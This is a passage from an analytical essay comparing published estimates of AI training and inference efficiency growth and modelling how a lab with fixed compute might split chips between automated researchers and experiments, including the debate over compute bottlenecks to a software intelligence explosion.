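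The two together multiplied training efficiency by 1.57 a year, a gain of 0.45 log points. Over six years that compounds to about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold from multiplying the separate gains. So the gains overlap, even though Patel and Han found that scores on one grid of models were mostly the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect.

Patel and Han think their rate is lower than Ho and colleagues' partly because their models were too small to benefit from scale-dependent changes to the training recipe. The gains from better data, however, could be smaller for large models. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier dataset. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, two of the main things labs now spend money on.

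### Estimates from benchmark scores

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 depend on training compute, release period and developer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, reaching a given score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the rate is roughly 1.2 log points a year. On a mathematics benchmark, the reduction was 11-fold, or about 1.5 log points a year.

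These rates cover only progress that all developers shared. Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got 60.5 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A rate for the whole field may therefore be a poor guide to any particular lab.

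Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached a similar estimate in 2025, which Tadepalli gives as 1.27 log points a year (95 percent interval 0.67 to 3.61), or about 3.6-fold. Their estimate includes some gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining in which a model learns to follow instructions and to reason.

Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI post is much higher, about 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training. That is 2.3 log points, and his 80 percent range is 2- to 50-fold, or 0.7 to 3.9 log points. He bases the guess on studies with central estimates between 3- and 20-fold a year, most of which capture post-training poorly because labs rarely publish how much compute they use for it. An analysis he cites found that early reasoning models matched earlier models on some benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. He says his guess might change from day to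 day.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt a 10-fold yearly gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its training would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, though the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent improvements explain much of the measured progress, but he isn't sure they are enough to explain a million-fold gain.

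### The argument that training gains are overstated

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes a stronger case for low figures. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by a factor of less than 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5 for the smaller refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for tricks they did not test.

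Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. Byrnes thinks some of the higher estimates count the same progress twice. He imagines a company that uses 60 percent of its chips' arithmetic capacity. When it buys more chips, usage drops to 40 percent because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. If its engineers get usage back to 60 percent, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, although it has already counted the new chips as growth in compute. With a fixed stock of chips, usage would not have dropped and there would be no gain to record.

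As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that performs about as well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how this might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log points per year over seven years |
|---|---|---|
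| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 0.26 |
| Better training data | 8 | 0.30 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 0.23 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| Total | 600 | 0.91 |

The total is close to Ho and colleagues' 0.99, but it falls to 0.66 without hardware, and to 0.36 if data is also removed. Byrnes chose the factors to show that his view could fit the total, and did not measure them. They also depend on his definition of a better algorithm, which excludes better data. Better data does reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed capability, so it belongs in training efficiency as defined here.

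Several commenters thought Byrnes had underestimated progress. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the Muon optimizer, doubles efficiency. Byrnes had first estimated a 3- to 5-fold gain from learning algorithms, and raised it to 10-fold after comments like this. A contributor to the Gundlach study replied that the newer techniques were left out deliberately because the study's scope ended in 2023.

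The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher model, which used no distillation, needed about a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families to reach the same score on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so data could explain the difference. The example is also weak evidence of progress over time, since the more efficient model was the older one.

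This commenter thought an earlier version of Byrnes's post was too generous in allowing up to a 20-fold gain from software tuned to the hardware. Published training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak capacity, which leaves room for less than a twofold gain.

Another commenter defended Ho and colleagues' method. Their data include many models of different sizes and dates after 2018, so the equation should show no progress if newer models were no better than older ones trained with the same compute. Byrnes replied that people easily misread the resulting number, but that he wasn't accusing Ho and colleagues of a mistake. The defense holds only if the data can separate the effects of time and compute, and Ho and colleagues list the difficulty of doing this as a weakness.

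Others objected to leaving out post-training. Reinforcement learning lets a smaller model do what once took a larger one, so they thought it could be expressed as an efficiency gain. The main difference between Byrnes's low figure and Ho's high one is whether post-training is counted.

### Putting the two rates side by side

*The Price of Progress* estimates that inference efficiency grows by 1.17 log points a year, based on the falling prices of open-weight models after correcting for cheaper hardware. Subtracting each training estimate from this figure gives the efficiency gap.

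| Source of the training estimate | What it covers | Log points per year | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, scale-independent part | Pretraining loss, without the two largest changes | 0.09 | +1.08 |
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | 0.26 | +0.91 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data in small pretraining runs | 0.45 | +0.72 |
| Forethought | Pretraining loss, compute held at 10¹⁸ operations | 0.64 | +0.53 |
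| Gundlach and colleagues, total | Pretraining loss as compute grew | 0.74 | +0.43 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | +0.18 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Benchmark score, progress shared by all developers | 1.24 | −0.07 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining, with some post-training | 1.27 | −0.10 |
| Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 2.30 | −1.13 |

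Tadepalli takes the closeness of 1.17 and 0.99 as a sign that measurements of training and inference agree. Byrnes thinks the similar numbers have unrelated causes, with inference gains coming mostly from distillation and training gains mostly from the growing advantage of Transformers at scale. The intervals are too wide for the match to be strong evidence. If the two errors are independent and roughly normal, the 90 percent interval for the gap of +0.18 runs from about −0.7 to +1.1.

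The sign of the gap changes partly because the estimates cover different kinds of progress. The inference figure is measured at a fixed benchmark score, so it includes the effects of better data, distillation and post-training. A training figure based on pretraining loss leaves out most of these effects, which makes the gap look larger. The estimates by Mertens and colleagues and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker are a closer match and put the gap near zero.

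Even these differ from the inference figure, because *The Price of Progress* followed only the best-value models, while Mertens and colleagues averaged over all developers. When they instead looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could reach a fixed, fairly low score, they found that the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years. That is close to 2 log points a year, which would make the gap about −0.8.

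Distillation probably exaggerates this fall. Studies of training compute usually count only the student's training and leave out the teacher's, so a distilled model appears to need very little compute to train. Removing distilled models would probably lower the training rate and increase the gap. It is unclear by how much, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, as Ho notes in his Epoch AI post.

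Overtraining raises measured inference efficiency and lowers measured training efficiency, even though the lab has only moved costs from inference to training.

Post-training can produce a real negative gap. A reasoning model can match a much larger model that answers directly, but it generates many more tokens. It therefore saves more training compute than inference compute, and may not save any inference compute.

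The two rates should also rest on the same assumption about growth in compute. The gap of +1.08 excludes scale-dependent gains from training but not from inference, even though small models got better partly because labs trained ever larger teachers. The earlier illustration of inference progress without growing compute gave 0.54 log points a year. Subtracting the scale-independent training rate of 0.09 leaves a gap of +0.45, while subtracting the 0.64 that Forethought's figures imply for a fixed scale leaves −0.10. Holding compute fixed for both rates therefore makes the gap smaller but leaves its sign uncertain.

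### Why a price fall is the wrong comparison

Roodman and Bye reported a 13-fold yearly fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score. Training efficiency improves roughly 3-fold a year. Comparing the two directly gives 2.56 against 1.10 in log points, an apparent gap of almost 1.5. At that rate, the number of researchers per experiment would more than quadruple every year.

But the price fall includes cheaper chips and shrinking markups, and the training figure includes neither. The corrections in the previous section reduce the 13-fold price fall to between 3.7- and 7.9-fold, and the gap to between 0.2 and 1.0. The two figures still aren't fully comparable, because the price data begin in 2023 and are for fixed benchmark scores, while the training data end in 2023 and are for a fixed pretraining loss. Ho's 10-fold guess for training includes post-training and better data, as the price fall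 does. Using that guess would make the corrected gap negative.

A comparison of the declines in training and inference costs would have to include the effect of cheaper hardware on both. The 600-fold fall in training cost from GPT-2 to nanochat includes that effect, but it comes from a single pair of small models.

### Measurements that would settle the sign

A lab could measure both rates in one experiment. It would train models at several sizes with last year's methods and this year's, on the same chips, and record how much compute each needs to reach the same score on research tasks. It would count post-training and any teacher model's compute, and report the results with and without distillation. Then it would have last year's and this year's best-value models do the same research tasks and compare how much compute they use. Subtracting the growth rate of training efficiency from that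 of inference efficiency would give the efficiency gap without using prices.

The smaller training runs would be affordable. At 40 percent of its peak speed, one H100 chip performs 10²¹ operations in about a month, 100 times as many as Patel and Han's largest runs used. A lab with thousands of chips could repeat Patel and Han's whole grid of recipes and datasets at that size and see whether the gains from data shrink and the gains from recipes grow. Testing the methods near the frontier would cost far more, but labs already collect some of that evidence when they prepare their final training runs.

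Outsiders can't do this for the largest models, because they lack the old recipes, the private data and the figures for post-training compute. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs among the biggest unknowns that company data could resolve. Their proposal covers only training, so a lab would also have to publish the matching figure for inference to show whether training or inference efficiency is growing faster.

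## How a lab should split fixed compute when the two rates differ

Whether inference or training efficiency improves faster, a lab can respond by changing how it splits its compute. In the 10,000-chip example, moving 3,000 chips from researchers to experiments brought the number of researchers per experiment back from 200 to 50. How many of those 3,000 chips the lab should move, if any, depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

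### Deriving the best split

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed number of researchers, and any beyond that number add nothing. At higher values, extra researchers can partly replace missing experiments, for example by designing each one more carefully. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

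Y is research output, L is research labor, E is the number of experiments, and a is the weight on labor, between 0 and 1. Doubling both inputs doubles Y. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a · E^(1−a), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

As before, L = s · C · I and E = (1 − s) · C · T, where C is the lab's total compute for both jobs and s is the researchers' share. One more unit of compute adds either I units of labor or T experiments. At the best split, both choices add the same amount of output, because otherwise the lab could gain by moving compute from one use to the other:

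a · L^(ρ−1) · I = (1 − a) · E^(ρ−1) · T

Since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, this rearranges to

L / E = [a / (1 − a)]^σ · (I / T)^σ

L/E also equals [s / (1 − s)] · (I / T), so dividing by I/T gives the split itself:

s / (1 − s) = [a / (1 − a)]^σ · (I / T)^(σ−1)

The factor with the weights stays constant, so if the efficiency gap is g log points a year, the best ratio of labor to experiments grows by σ · g log points a year, and s / (1 − s) grows by (σ − 1) · g.

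The table shows the best response of the lab with 10,000 chips when I quadruples and T does not change, assuming an even split was best beforehand.

| σ | Chips for researchers | Researchers | Experiments | Researchers per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 160 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | 13,333 | 133 | 100 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 40 | 800 |

At σ = 0, the ratio stays at 50, and the lab moves chips from researchers to experiments. At σ = 1, the lab leaves its chips where they are, and the ratio rises by the full factor of four. Above 1, researchers substitute for experiments so well that the lab cuts experiments to run more researchers.

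When the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and experiments is below 1, the lab gives a smaller share of its chips to the input whose efficiency has grown faster. If inference efficiency grows faster, the lab moves chips from researchers to experiments. It still ends up with more researchers than before, but experiments are now scarcer relative to researchers, so an extra chip adds more when used for experiments. If training efficiency grows faster instead, the lab moves chips toward researchers.

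### A worked example

Suppose that σ is 0.5, the two weights are equal, and I, T and C all start at 1. Then ρ is −1, and the production function simplifies to

Y = 2LE / (L + E)

The best split at the start is half and half, so L, E and Y are all 0.5.

Now let I rise to 10 and T to 3. This would take about two years if inference efficiency grew by 1.17 log points a year and training efficiency by 0.56, both within the range of published estimates. The best value of s / (1 − s) falls to (10/3)^(−0.5), or 0.55, so the researchers' share falls from 50 to 35 percent. The ratio of labor to experiments rises by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.3 if the lab had kept an even split. Research output rises by a factor of 5.0.

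| I | T | Researchers' share | Change in labor per experiment | Output with the best split | Output with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 35% | 1.8 times | 5.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 3 | 10 | 65% | 0.55 times | 5.0 times | 4.6 times |
| 10 | 1 | 24% | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Unlimited | 1 | Close to 0 | Unlimited | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |

Changing the split adds less than 10 percent to output in the first two rows, so a lab that was slow to reallocate its chips would lose little. When only inference efficiency improves, changing the split adds 27 percent.

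Even unlimited inference efficiency raises output only fourfold. As labor grows without limit, output Y approaches 2E, so it depends only on experiments. If the lab keeps an even split, E stays at 0.5 and output doubles. Moving almost all its chips to experiments doubles E to 1 and doubles output again.

The last two rows assume that experiments use no inference. In the earlier mix of pretraining, reinforcement learning and tests, generating text took 41 percent of experiment compute. If that generation also needed only a tenth of the compute, T would rise from 1 to about 1.6, and output would rise by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.3. If it needed no compute, the limit would rise from 4 to 6.8.

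For small changes, there is a simpler rule that doesn't require knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that when a lab minimizes its costs, the percentage gain in research from 1 percent more of an input equals that input's share of spending. With fixed compute and no human labor, this means

growth of output = s · growth of I + (1 − s) · growth of T

In the two-year example, output grows by 0.86 log points a year at the start, when s is one half, and by 0.77 at the end. If σ stays below 1, output growth eventually approaches the slower of the two efficiency growth rates. If the gap stays positive, s keeps falling and growth approaches that of training efficiency. If the gap is negative, growth approaches that of inference efficiency.

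### How fast research could go with unlimited labor

The same production function is central to a dispute over whether a lack of compute would stop a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) holds compute for experiments fixed and lets AI labor grow without limit. With equal weights, the pace of software progress can then reach at most 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level.

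| ρ | σ | Maximum speed | Maximum speed if researchers start with half the chips and give them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 8 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 64 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 203 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit | No limit |

The first three columns follow Forethought. The last column adds the option of changing the split, which doubles the number of experiments and therefore every limit.

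In a post that Forethought quotes, Epoch AI argues that the limit is probably low. It knows of no good estimate of substitutability for AI research, but notes that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI thinks even that value would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

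Forethought is not sure how Epoch AI got "tenfold", but reconstructs the argument using the sixfold limit on the speedup at ρ = −0.4. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would slow once the speedup neared that limit. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speedup to between 2 and 100 times.

Forethought finds most of these limits implausibly low. It asks how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of maximally intelligent AI researchers started work today. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimize every part of the software and come up with much better ideas, so Forethought considers a maximum speedup below 10x implausible and one below 30x somewhat implausible. Estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck because a washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

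This argument relies on an intuition about the maximum speed, informed by conversations with AI researchers. Someone who finds a tenfold limit believable has no reason to accept the higher value of ρ, and Forethought acknowledges that a skeptic could hold this view.

Its other objections are about using economic estimates at all:

- The data usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labor to capital, while an intelligence explosion would involve changes of several orders of magnitude.
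- The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher to the level of the best employee would speed up progress sixfold.
- Substitution is easier over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.
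- A lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

Forethought also points out that labor could in principle replace compute completely, since enough AI researchers could do a neural network's calculations themselves. This would not save a lab any chips, because those researchers run on chips too.

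Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that values in this range give similar results early in an acceleration. The formula only partly supports the second claim. With 1,000 times as much labor and unchanged experiments, research would go 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, which is already a threefold difference. With 100,000 times as much labor, it would go 20 and 316 times as fast, a difference of about sixteenfold.

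Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) guess in *Takeoff Forecast* that if AI made the coding part of research about 100 times faster, overall software progress would become about 5 times faster. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the production function gives a sixfold speedup from a hundredfold increase in labor. But the comparison is loose, because in their scenario people still choose most of the experiments, which would slow research down even with plentiful compute.

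More efficient training raises all these limits. If T triples, the lab can run three times as many experiments on the same chips, so every maximum in the table triples. Forethought similarly argues that the true bottleneck is the number of experiments rather than compute. The limits would then be permanent only if training efficiency stopped improving or the additional experiments were too small to be useful.

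Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. It defines one as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

The limits also depend on the weights, which Forethought treats as less important than ρ. If ρ is −0.4, lowering the weight on labor from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the maximum speed from 6 to 1.7, while raising the weight to 0.8 increases the maximum speed to 56. When the formula measures both inputs relative to their present levels, the weight on labor is the percentage gain in research from 1 percent more labor. Labor's share of a lab's spending can be used to estimate that weight, by Cunningham and colleagues' rule.

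### How labs divide their research compute

Labs have published little about this split. The best-known figure is that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues treat all of that 90 percent as experimental compute, and cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

The figure rests on rough estimates. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from documents prepared for investors in September 2024, which included projections for the final quarter. For GPT-4.5, it estimated the cost of the final run from the likely number of chips, how long they ran and their rental price. That cost is about $130 million if every input is at the low end of its range, and about $1.2 billion if every input is at the high end. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations in training and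 converted that into a cost, using standard assumptions about how fully the chips were used and their hourly price.

The figure also predates any significant use of automated researchers, so it can't show how a lab would divide its compute between them and their experiments.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a model family, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but does not give the share itself. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

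Over the same six months, the number of tokens OpenAI's agents used internally grew only about 22-fold. If both figures covered the same work and total research compute did not shrink, compute per token must have risen at least 4.5-fold, perhaps because researchers switched to larger models. But the token figure may also include agents outside research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, provides the closest thing to a published split. Two days earlier, Cunningham and colleagues had reported that no data existed on labs' spending on inference for research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of its AI R&D compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

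It is unclear whether the 12 percent includes experiments that AI agents launched. If it covers only running the agents, everything else took about seven times as much compute. If it also includes their experiments, running the agents took less than 12 percent. The remaining 88 percent may include final training runs as well as experiments.

In the August figures, OpenAI's researchers used a median of over $600 of inference a day at customer prices, with a 90th percentile of over $7,000. These figures allow a rough comparison. If usage follows a lognormal distribution, in which a few people use far more than the rest, the average would be about $3,800 a day, or $3.8 million for every thousand researchers.

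Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion and estimates that the company split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference. At the same split, R&D would get about $68 million of compute a day in 2026, so every thousand researchers would use 5 or 6 percent of it. The true share is probably lower, since customer prices usually include a profit margin.

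Any such estimate soon goes out of date. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures researchers' usage by its value at customer prices. If AI researchers used 12 percent of a lab's research compute and their compute use doubled every month, they would need nearly all of it after three months, so growth would have to slow unless the lab got more chips.

Forecasters also expect experiments to get most of the compute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects labs to use at least five times as much compute for experiments as for inference once AI does much of the research. One condition in Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder is that 5 percent of a company's compute is enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers. They don't predict from this how much compute a company would choose to use for the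 copies.

### What a small researcher share would mean

More efficient inference helps a lab less than in the worked example if the lab already uses most of its compute for experiments. The next table compares a lab that starts with an even split to one that starts by giving researchers 12 percent of its compute. It assumes that each starting split is optimal, that AI does all the research labor and that σ is 0.5.

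| Change in efficiency | Output, researchers start at 50% | Output, researchers start at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| I rises tenfold | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |
| T rises tenfold | 2.3 times | 6.3 times |
| I rises tenfold, T threefold | 5.0 times | 3.4 times |
| I becomes unlimited | 4.0 times | 1.3 times |

Even if inference took no compute, the second lab's research output would rise by less than a third, because only 12 percent of its chips could be moved. At Greenblatt's ratio of five to one, output would rise by 44 percent.

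These results may understate the value of more efficient inference, because people still do much of the research. Earlier work that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Labor's total share of spending is therefore larger than the share of compute that runs AI researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, some of the value of human labor should shift to inference, which would give labs a reason to use more of their chips for inference.

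A different production function would also favor giving researchers a much larger share. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ is 1. If AI did all the labor, the best split would give researchers 55 percent of the chips, no matter how efficient the researchers became.

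That is far from Anthropic's 12 percent and Greenblatt's own ratio of five to one. The continuing role of human researchers could explain the difference, or a true σ below 1 combined with inference that takes little compute. At σ = 0.5, however, moving from 55 percent to one sixth would require I to grow about 37 times as much as T. Labs may also not have found the best split yet.

In Tadepalli's model, more productive researchers make experiments more valuable, so a lab that can buy more chips has a reason to expand its R&D compute. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share at less than half after accounting for the added compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments only by taking chips from AI researchers or making training more efficient.

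The best split also matters for proposals to slow AI development by limiting the compute research agents may use, which EconoTimes reports Anthropic discussed. If σ is below 1 and inference efficiency grows faster than training efficiency, the best share for AI researchers falls over time. A limit on that share would then become easier to meet each year, even though it would allow a growing number of researchers. Further automation would tend to raise the best share.

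*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records that would make the split between AI researchers and experiments easier to observe. Companies would log the chip-hours of every job and label each job by type, with internal inference separate from R&D. The log would show the split if companies counted training runs launched by agents as R&D, and also gave separate labels to final training runs and to internal inference that doesn't run AI researchers.

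## Whether cheaper training yields more useful experiments

The formulas for the best split assume that each experiment trains a model to a fixed capability, so more efficient training lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips. They help only if experiments at that capability remain informative as the lab's best models improve.

### Fixed-capability and near-frontier experiments

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues that the scarce input in AI research is the number of experiments rather than compute itself. More efficient training allows more experiments, so a software intelligence explosion would increase both labor and experiments. The usual argument for a bottleneck assumes that one of them cannot grow.

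Davidson also expects skeptics to reply that perhaps labs learn what they need only from near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to their largest training runs, and that better algorithms can't increase the number of those experiments.

Suppose a lab's largest training run takes 10²⁶ operations and a near-frontier experiment takes 1 percent of that, or 10²⁴. If the lab has 10²⁶ operations a month for experiments, it can run 100 of these experiments a month. Then its engineers make training ten times as efficient. Training a model as good as the ones in the earlier experiments now takes 10²³ operations, so the lab could run 1,000 such experiments a month. But the lab also uses the better methods in its largest run, which still takes 10²⁶ operations and now produces a much better model. A near-frontier experiment, at 1 percent of that run, still takes 10²⁴ operations, so the lab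 can run only 100 a month, as before.

If F is the compute for the largest run and f is the fraction of it that an experiment needs, then

near-frontier experiments = (1 − s) · C / (f · F)

Training efficiency, T, does not appear because it cancels out. Whitfill and Wu (2025) note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms improve the experiments and the largest run in the same proportion.

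At a fixed split, the number of researchers per near-frontier experiment therefore grows as fast as inference efficiency alone. In intermediate cases, a lab uses part of each gain in training efficiency to make its experiments larger and the rest to run more of them. The table shows the resulting gap, in log points per year, if inference efficiency grows by 1.17. It uses two of the published rates for training efficiency: 0.99, from Ho and colleagues' study of language models, and 2.30, from Anson Ho's later guess.

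| Part of the training gain that goes into larger experiments (log scale) | Gap if T grows by 0.99 | Gap if T grows by 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed-capability experiments) | +0.18 | −1.13 |
| Half | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| All (near-frontier experiments) | +1.17 | +1.17 |

The type of experiment a lab needs matters about as much as the disagreement over how fast training efficiency grows. If only near-frontier experiments count, the gap is positive no matter how fast training efficiency grows.

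### A decade of scarcer frontier experiments

Davidson has two answers to the skeptic. First, labs might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of their compute. Second, near-frontier experiments have already become much rarer over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed if these experiments were a true bottleneck.

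The second answer counts experiments worldwide, but a lab can maintain its own number of experiments by buying more chips. About a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If each experiment cost 1 percent as much as the largest run, the other nine tenths could have paid for at least 900 experiments. Near-frontier experiments could therefore become scarce worldwide but remain plentiful at the few companies that make most of the advances.

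It is also hard to tell whether progress slowed. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes a steady exponential rate, so it would not show a slowdown. Because much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, the rate could have stayed high even if researchers were making fewer discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that staff at leading labs grew two- to threefold a year. More researchers may have made up for scarcer experiments. This would be possible if researchers and experiments are moderate complements, but not if every discovery needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. Davidson's history is therefore good evidence against the strictest version of the skeptic's reply, but weak evidence against milder versions.

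A fixed stock of chips would make extrapolation easier in one respect, because the gap between an experiment of fixed capability and the largest training run would widen more slowly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to the same review. Together with a 2.7-fold yearly gain in efficiency, this growth has widened the gap about 12-fold a year. Without new chips, the gap would widen only 2.7-fold a year, unless automated researchers sped up the efficiency gains.

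### Evidence from four labs' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments, from how labs spend their money. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They assume that AI contributed no research labor in those years, so labor means human staff.

Whitfill and Wu infer how easily compute replaces labor from how companies respond to price changes. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will use more compute per employee. If compute replaces labor easily, compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the relative price of labor, and compute's share of the budget grows. If the two are complements, compute per employee rises by a smaller percentage, and compute's share shrinks. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ, the percentage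 by which research compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. They allow for lasting differences between companies.

When they count all research compute, σ is 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. When they instead count near-frontier experiments, by dividing research compute by training compute, σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

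Both results come from the same trends. As the price of computing fell steeply relative to wages, labs spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if compute were a good substitute for labor. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. That labs spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as they became more expensive suggests that labor could not easily replace them.

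Random error is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard errors, which include uncertainty about the data, are 0.66 and 0.42, so one estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the other is more than two below.

Neither version measures fixed-capability experiments, because the first counts raw compute and ignores training efficiency. If T multiplies the number of experiments, cost minimization gives

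ln(compute / staff) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + (σ − 1) · ln T + constant

Omitting the middle term overstates σ if T rose along with the relative price of labor. If T grew k times as fast as that price, an estimate of 2.58 implies a true σ of 1 + 1.58 / (1 + k). With k = 2, σ is about 1.5. The correction brings the estimate closer to 1 but never below it.

| What the lab combines with labor | Does more efficient training increase it? | σ |
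|---|---|---|
| Research compute | No | 2.58 |
| Fixed-capability experiments | Yes | About 1.5, if k = 2 |
| Near-frontier experiments | No | −0.10 |

The choice of experiment determines whether T belongs in the ratio and affects how much the ratio matters. With fixed-capability experiments, T belongs in the ratio, and researchers can replace experiments fairly well. With near-frontier experiments, T drops out of the ratio and a shortage of experiments does the most harm, so a lab gains from more efficient inference mainly by moving chips from researchers to experiments.

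Whitfill and Wu explain that if σ is below 1 and research compute is fixed, a software intelligence explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, so much easier that a constant human workforce could also cause the explosion. They find this fairly implausible.

### Weaknesses of the spending data

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They therefore assume a constant number of near-frontier experiments. They warn that if the ratio has changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

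The assumption also changes what the second regression measures. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation, since research compute is assumed to be a third of it. Once training compute cancels, the regression tests only whether companies with the same training compute had fewer staff when labor was relatively expensive. The data show almost no such effect, which is weak evidence that experiments and researchers are complements.

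Their argument for preferring the second version has the same problem. They reason that if the first version were right, controlling for training compute would not change the estimate of σ, but it did. This is weak evidence because the research compute figures were themselves derived from training compute.

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Many wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips each company used is partly guesswork. Companies' hiring and chip purchases may also affect the prices they pay. The results did not change direction in any robustness check, but these checks could not replace the missing figures. In their review, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

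### Whether small runs predict large ones

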